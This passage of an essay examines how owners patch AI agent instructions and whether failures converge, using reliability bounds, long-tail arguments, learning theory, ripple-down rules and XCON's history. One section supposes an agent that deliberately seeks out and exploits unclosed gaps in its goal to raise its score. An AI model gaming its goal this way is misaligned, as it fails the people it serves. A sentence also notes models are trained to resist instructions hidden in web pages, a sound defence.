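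Xu and Wu think this happens because the agent receives the file as an instruction but sees the code only as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When the user's instructions included a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code if it conflicted with the file, the share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%. Codex also stopped rewriting old code, and every test passed.

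So the repair for outdated clauses was another clause, which is also incomplete. In all 40 projects, the file was wrong and the code was right. But when a team is moving away from an old convention, its file describes what it wants and its code doesn't yet comply, so the extra sentence would probably make agents continue the old convention. The agent needs to know whether a line is a rule to obey or a description of how things were when someone wrote it. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, whereas "we use print for progress messages" is a description that the agent can check against the code.

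### Reasons for the agent to read

A reason can help an agent decide whether a clause still applies, and can help the next person who edits the clause. If the clause says "leave anything from my airline in the inbox, because flight times change", the agent has grounds to archive the airline's advertisements and to leave a railway company's notice about a cancelled train in the inbox. Giving one reason might therefore save the user from writing several exceptions.

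Anthropic made a similar choice for its Claude models. Its January 2026 constitution, which it uses in training, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand the reasons to act well in situations nobody foresaw, while a model that only follows rules may apply them rigidly even when doing so defeats their purpose. Anthropic kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases because they make behaviour more predictable and are harder to argue away.

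The evidence on giving reasons to a finished agent is thin and mixed. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5, the model stopped working around a policy once the instructions included the policy's purpose. In one version of Chakrabarti's experiment, the model that wrote the answers could also read the comments, but it met no more of the requirements than before, and the prompts ended up 28.5% too long instead of the right length. However, those comments were notes on past failures and guesses about requirements such as using a certain word exactly five times. They gave no purpose that the model could apply to a new case, so the result is weak evidence about a clause like the one for the airline.

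Like a purpose clause, an explanation leaves the agent some room to interpret. If the owner writes "do not delete anything, because I might need it later", the agent may decide that nobody will ever need a two-year-old receipt, and delete it. The owner can recover an archived message but perhaps not a deleted one, so it is safer to state the ban on deleting as a firm rule and put the reason in a comment that only the owner reads.

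## When patching converges and when it does not

Most owners would accept a long instruction if the agent stopped failing. Whether the failures stop depends on the gaps in the goal (the kinds of cases it handles wrongly) and on how well the owner repairs them.

In the best case, the goal starts with a fixed number of gaps, N, that don't overlap. Each gap comes up at its own constant rate, and the owner notices and permanently closes it the first time it causes a failure. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) explain a limit, which they first published in 1996, on how often such a system can still fail after T runs. Their reasoning about software faults applies equally to gaps in a goal.

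Let λ be the share of runs in which a particular gap causes a failure.

1. The chance that the gap hasn't come up in T runs, and so is still open, is about e^(−λT).
2. An open gap causes λ failures per run, so the expected failure rate from this gap is λe^(−λT).
3. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The expected failure rate from one gap is therefore never more than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718.
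4. For N gaps together, it is never more than N/(eT).

With 100 gaps and 10,000 runs, the limit is 100/27,183, or about one failure in 272 runs. The table shows how much a single gap contributes after 10,000 runs.

| How often the gap comes up | Chance that it is still open | Expected failures from it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 runs | 0.005% | One in 22 million runs |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 37% | One in 27,183 runs |
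| Once in 100,000 runs | 90% | One in 110,517 runs |
| Once in 1,000,000 runs | 99% | One in 1,010,050 runs |

The owner has almost certainly closed the common gaps, and the very rare ones seldom cause trouble. Gaps that come up about once in the time the owner has been watching cause the most trouble. If there were 100 such gaps, the owner would have closed about 63 and would still have about 37 to discover.

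For an inbox, counting messages is more useful than counting evenings. An owner who gets 40 messages a day reaches 10,000 in 250 days, and the limit of one failure in 272 messages is still about one a week. Lowering that limit to one failure in ten weeks would take 100,000 messages, or almost seven years.

Bishop and Bloomfield also work out the chance of getting through a further t runs without any failure. When Nt is much smaller than T, this chance is at least

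1 − Nt/(eT).

Suppose the owner will be away for two weeks, during which 560 messages will arrive, and wants a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong. To guarantee that chance, the owner would first have to use the agent for about 206,000 messages, or 14 years, if the goal started with 100 gaps, but for only 52 days if it started with one.

The limit holds whatever the individual rates are, but to use it the owner needs a value for N, the number of gaps in the inbox instruction, which nobody can count. Bishop and Bloomfield show that an average over the plausible values of N can safely be used instead, though the owner still has to guess that average.

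### Gaps with very different rates

Real gaps probably don't all have the worst possible rate. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) describes a pattern seen at Siemens and elsewhere, in which each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the previous fault's.

Suppose the most common gap in a goal comes up once in 10 runs, the next once in 20, the next once in 40, and so on without end. After 10,000 runs, the expected failure rate is about one in 6,900. That is 25 times lower than the limit for 100 gaps, even though this goal has infinitely many, because nearly all of them are too rare to matter.

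Research at IBM in 1984 similarly found that most of the benefit of installing software fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent failures and turned up early in a program's life. After some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer seemed better off waiting for a fault to cause trouble, partly because fixes can introduce new errors. An inbox owner might likewise leave out a clause against a failure that would happen once in 30 years, unless it would be very serious.

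### Repairs that come late or open new gaps

Owners don't notice every failure. If a gap causes d failures on average before the owner closes it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). For an owner who notices half of the failures, d is 2, and the limit in the example doubles to one failure in 136 runs. If an owner can never recognise a certain kind of failure, they will never close the gap that causes it, and the limit doesn't apply.

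A repair can also open a new gap, as when the ban on snoozing led the agent to mark a flight notice as spam. Suppose each repair opens r new gaps on average. The first N repairs then lead to rN more, those lead to r²N more, and the expected total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

| New gaps per repair (r) | Total repairs for a goal with 100 gaps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
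| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Making repairs carefully helps most when r is high. Lowering r from 0.2 to 0.1 avoids about 14 repairs, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 avoids 500. Replacing N with the new total in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula would be a mistake, though, because a gap that the latest repair opened hasn't had 10,000 runs in which to appear.

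Nobody seems to have measured r for written instructions. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed inconsistencies in about 1.2% of the prompt revisions they studied, but that figure includes only flaws visible in the text. r may also rise as the text gets longer, because models follow each instruction less reliably when given more of them. If so, nearly all of the first few clauses would help, but a later one might cause as many problems as it fixed.

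### Rare cases that don't run out

Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, compares two situations in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they see.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind comes up | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
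| Seen in a billion miles of testing | Every kind, about 10 times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Surprises after the fixes | With luck, none | One in 1.01 million miles |

Before testing, the two cars have identical safety records. The engineers make the first almost perfectly safe, but about a thousand repairs improve the second by only 1%. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit still holds for the second car, but it is useless because it allows one surprise in about 27,000 miles, a far worse rate than the car had before any repairs.

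The second car is an example of a heavy tail, in which very many rare kinds of case together cause a large share of the problems. The example is a warning rather than a measurement, because Koopman puts a question mark after the suggestion that real roads are like this. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says a heavy tail could make it impossible to rely on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

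It's possible to work out how slowly such a cycle improves for one common type of heavy tail. Suppose that the k-th most common kind of case has a probability proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. After T cases, the owner has probably met most kinds with a probability above 1/T, and there are roughly T^(1/a) of those. The chance that the next case belongs to a kind the owner has never met is then roughly proportional to

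T^(−(1 − 1/a)).

If a is 2, this is T^(−0.5), and the owner needs four times as many cases to halve the chance. If a is 1.25, it is T^(−0.2), and the owner needs 32 times as many. Someone who has used the agent for a year would have to wait another 31 years to see surprises half as often. The failures still converge, since their chance eventually falls below any level, but too slowly for an owner to benefit much in a lifetime.

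Broader repairs reduce the number of repairs needed. If each fix to Koopman's second car covered 1,000 related kinds of surprise, the engineers would face only 100 groups, and the car would be in the same position as the first one. Koopman likewise recommends using what the cars have encountered on the road to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. For an inbox, the rule "leave unopened mail where it is" covers more cases than a clause about one airline.

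The other remedy is for the agent to get help when it doesn't recognise a case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that remote assistance plays a large part in making self-driving cars safe, and that companies should take its effectiveness more seriously. An e-mail agent can ask for help far more easily than a moving car can, because most messages can wait an hour, but it still has to recognise that a message is unusual.

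### Agents that search and goals that move

The limit also assumes that gaps come up by chance, but an agent that looks for ways to score well will seek out gaps that help it do so. Suppose a goal has 100 gaps that all raise the agent's score, and the agent always uses one that the owner hasn't closed yet. It fails in each of the first 100 runs. After 99 runs, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula would put the failure rate at no more than 37%, but the real rate is still 100%.

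After the hundredth repair, however, this agent has nothing left to exploit. An agent that came across the same gaps by accident might take decades to reveal them all. So an agent that searches hard for gaps is harmful when it handles real mail but useful in a test with made-up mail, provided the list of gaps is finite and the repairs last. But companies that moved their tax homes kept finding new methods for more than a decade, and an agent that becomes more capable may find options that an earlier version could not have used.

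Failures also can't stop completely if the goal keeps changing. Suppose changes in the owner's life, such as joining a club or moving house, open one new gap a month. Some gaps may come from the owner's standards, which can shift as developers' standards do while they grade outputs. If every new gap eventually comes up and the owner closes it after one failure, the agent will in the long run fail about once a month, even after the owner has closed all the old gaps. The rate can fall only if the owner anticipates the changes, notices them before they cause a failure, or writes clauses broad enough to cover them.

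### How long the text gets

If the owner writes one clause for each gap, creates no new gaps and never deletes anything, the length of the text depends on the kind of gaps in the goal.

| Gaps in the goal | Extra use needed to halve the failures | Number of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, N | In the worst case, twice as many runs | Never more than N |
| Endless, each half as common as the one before | Twice as many runs | One more each time the runs double |
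| Endless, heavy tail with a = 2 | Four times as many runs | Doubles when the failures halve |
| Endless, heavy tail with a = 1.25 | 32 times as many runs | Grows 16-fold when the failures halve |
| New ones at a steady rate | No amount of use is enough in the long run | Grows steadily without limit |

In the second row, the number of clauses grows without limit, but too slowly to be a problem. With the rates used earlier, the owner would have about 11 clauses after 10,000 runs and 18 after a million. The trade-off in the fourth row is much worse, because the agent might ignore a good part of a text 16 times as long.

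Deletion matters most in the last row. If clauses go out of date as fast as new ones become necessary, an owner can keep the text the same length by deleting the old ones, even as its contents change completely. The histories of rule files suggest that people rarely do this, since they become less likely to delete an instruction as it gets older.

### Failures as counterexamples

The calculations so far treat each gap separately. In learning theory, the mathematical study of how a learner can work out a rule from examples, a failure is evidence about the whole goal. The learner starts with a set of candidate goals, one of which is what the person wants. Every failure rules out the candidates that would have led to the same mistake.

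The computer scientist Dana Angluin formalized this idea in the 1980s. In her model, the learner proposes a rule and asks a teacher whether it is equivalent to the correct one. The teacher either says yes or gives a counterexample, a case in which the two rules lead to different answers. Angluin called this question an equivalence query.

Suppose mail comes in 20 kinds, and the owner wants the agent to archive some kinds and keep the others. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to sort them, and each is a candidate goal. If the agent archives a flight notice and the owner objects, the objection rules out the half of the candidates that archive flight notices. The next failure, with another kind of mail, halves the number again. After at most 20 failures, only the right goal is left.

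A learner can guarantee this kind of progress with any finite set of M candidates by treating each case as the majority of the remaining candidates would. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of them are wrong too and are ruled out, so it makes at most log₂ M mistakes. If it instead tries candidates in an arbitrary order, in the worst case each mistake rules out only one candidate and it makes M − 1 mistakes.

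These guarantees hold in whatever order the cases arrive, even if an opponent picks the most awkward case each time. But they limit only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. If one of the 20 kinds of mail arrives once in ten years, the last failure may not happen for years.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses the same loop to generate programs automatically. One part proposes a program that works on all the examples collected so far. A second part searches for an input on which the program breaks the specification, and adds that input to the examples. If the number of possible programs is finite and the check is reliable, the process must end, either with a correct program or with proof that none of the possible programs is correct.

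The second part of that software needs a complete specification to check against, which the owner of an inbox doesn't have. Angluin's teacher also knows the right rule well enough to say when the learner has found it, but an owner can only say that nothing has gone wrong lately, which proves little when failures are rare.

The guarantees also require the right goal to be among the candidates, so the agent must be able to represent what the owner wants. If whether to keep a newsletter really depends on the owner's mood, no sorting of mail into 20 kinds will be right. The owner's standard must also stay the same, and their corrections must be accurate. One wrong correction, such as a grade that a developer gives only to stay consistent with earlier ones, can permanently rule out the right goal.

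Whether patching converges also depends on how broadly the agent reads a correction, as it did for the robot that broke one vase after another. If the agent concludes only that this one flight notice should have stayed in the inbox, it rules out very few candidate goals, and every new notice can cause another failure.

### Ripple-down rules in medical laboratories

Ripple-down rules are a method for building a computer system entirely from such corrections. Paul Compton, a computer scientist in Sydney, has worked on them for about 30 years. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert using it adds an exception to the rule that produced the mistake. The exception applies only to cases that reach that rule.

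An inbox agent built this way might have the following rules after four corrections.

| Rule | If the message is | The agent should | This is an exception to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything at all | Archive it | Nothing |
| 2 | Unopened | Leave it in the inbox | Rule 1 |
| 3 | An advertisement | Archive it | Rule 2 |
| 4 | From the owner's airline | Leave it in the inbox | Rule 3 |
| 5 | Waiting for an answer | Leave it in the inbox | Rule 1, if rule 2 doesn't apply |

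Suppose an unopened notice says that a flight leaves early, but looks like an advertisement because it also offers cheap hotel rooms. Rule 1 would archive it, rule 2 overrides rule 1, rule 3 overrides rule 2, and rule 4 overrides rule 3, so the notice stays in the inbox.

Suppose the owner has opened a message in which a garage advertises winter tyres and asks whether Tuesday would suit. Rule 2 doesn't apply because the owner has opened the message, so the agent never looks at rule 3. Rule 5 keeps the message in the inbox. With an ordinary list of instructions, the agent would have had to choose between "archive advertisements" and "leave any message that is waiting for my answer".

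The system also stores the case that led to each rule. When rule 3 wrongly archives the flight notice, the system shows the owner that notice next to the advertisement that led to rule 3. The owner picks a feature that only the notice has, so the advertisement is still archived. *Paul Compton's home page* describes the aim as correcting a mistake without harming what the system could already do, and without each change becoming harder than the last.

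This keeps r in the earlier formula low but above zero, because the check covers only stored cases. For example, rule 4 will also keep the airline's real advertisements in the inbox. The structure can also force people to repeat themselves. If the garage's message is unopened, rule 3 archives it, and the owner has to add the clause about answers again, as an exception to rule 3.

The method has been tested longest in pathology laboratories, where doctors add comments to explain test results. Experts in medicine, rather than programming or AI, wrote the rules. The first of these systems in clinical use, PEIRS, grew to 2,000 rules.

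Later systems grew larger. At one very large pathology practice, with laboratories in Australia and Asia, pathologists wrote 16,558 rules for seven systems that interpreted 6,302,456 cases. They spent 353 hours in total, or about 77 seconds per rule. They added one rule for roughly every 380 cases, so if each rule corrected one bad report, they found mistakes in about 0.26% of the reports. This is only a rough indication of the error rate, because pathologists may have added some rules to improve comments that weren't wrong, and they couldn't correct mistakes they missed. It is also an average over the whole period, so we can't tell from it whether mistakes became rarer.

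*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), by Compton and three colleagues, reports from several years of logs that the rules did not stabilize and that experts were still adding to them years after they began. Experts could add a rule very quickly, however large or old the system was. Compton and his colleagues assume that the changes were needed and that the ease of the method encouraged experts to make them. They leave open whether experts in other fields would do the same.

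Changes in medicine may explain some of the additions, but probably not all. In *Knowledge maintenance*, a survey of research on keeping such systems up to date, Menzies (1999) says that a written record of what experts know may never reach a final form, even in a stable field. He cites an earlier system Compton worked on that always needed one more important addition. He also cites machine-learning experiments in which more experience always allowed further improvement and sometimes required a large reorganisation of what the system had learned. Such a reorganisation is difficult in a structure that accepts only exceptions.

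Ripple-down rules can also correct a system that someone else built. The other system's answer is the default, and an expert adds a rule wherever that answer is wrong. Compton lists projects that did this for detecting duplicate invoices and judging credit risk. This approach might also suit an agent built on a language model, with the same strengths and limits as other automatic checks.

### Rules that changed with the products

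The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had a system whose requirements kept changing. Its customers could combine parts in a huge number of ways, and some orders lacked essential parts or included incompatible ones. From 1980, Digital used a program first called R1 and later XCON to complete the orders and work out where each component should go. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, say a typical machine had about 90 components and the program's first version drew on a database of some 4,000 parts.

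Specialists wrote and maintained XCON's rules. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Polit, who worked at Digital, describes how a group of mostly ordinary engineers needed about a year and much help from the university that built the program before they could maintain it themselves.

| When | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| First version, 1980 | About 750 |
| About a year later, when Digital's engineers took over | About 1,000 |
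| Polit's account, 1984 | 2,500 |
| Bobrow and colleagues' account, 1986 | About 3,500 |
| Soloway and colleagues' account, 1987 | 6,200 |

The last two figures were published only a year apart, so the lower one may already have been out of date, or people may have counted rules differently. The direction is clear either way.

According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost cancelled the project three times because the program made mistakes early on and people expected an expert system to be an expert from the start. A group sorted the problems that users reported into five types: a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the order itself, and a mistake by the person complaining. Someone was responsible for each of the first four. An inbox owner who writes a new clause after every bad evening is treating all five types of problem as a missing rule.

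This worked well enough that XCON came to configure more than 97% of the orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers. But only some of the added rules filled gaps in the original ones. Bobrow and colleagues break down about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose.

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of what the program knew | A little under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve its output | 10% |
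| New types of computer | About 35% |
| A wider task, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

About half of XCON's new rules therefore covered things nobody had asked the first version to do. The other half were refinements, some of them probably to rules that already worked. Even if the original rules had been perfect, XCON would have needed more than a thousand additions.

It would also have needed constant revision. Wright and colleagues (1993) cite an estimate by Digital that 40% to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed every year. Soloway and colleagues (1987) say in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half the rules changed each year. With 6,200 rules, that is around 3,100 changes a year, or 60 a week.

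Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory at that point, but the rules were becoming harder to change. Digital was already writing a successor in a new language, RIME, that was supposed to make maintenance easier. So the failures stayed acceptable to the company only because it kept paying people to revise the rules.

Digital and its partners spent far more time per added rule than the pathologists' 77 seconds. They spent more than 50 person-years turning the first version into a product with about 3,500 rules. At 1,700 hours per person-year, that is at least 30 hours for each added rule. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Digital's includes all the work on the program, while the pathologists' covers only the time they spent adding rules.

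The tasks also differed in how much one decision affected others. A pathologist can correct the comment on one patient's test result without affecting another patient's, but moving one component inside a computer can leave no room for another. Digital's staff sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because a new one interacted with the old ones. An inbox is more like the laboratory, since what an agent does with one message rarely affects the next. A coding agent's rule file is probably more like XCON, because its instructions all apply to the same program.
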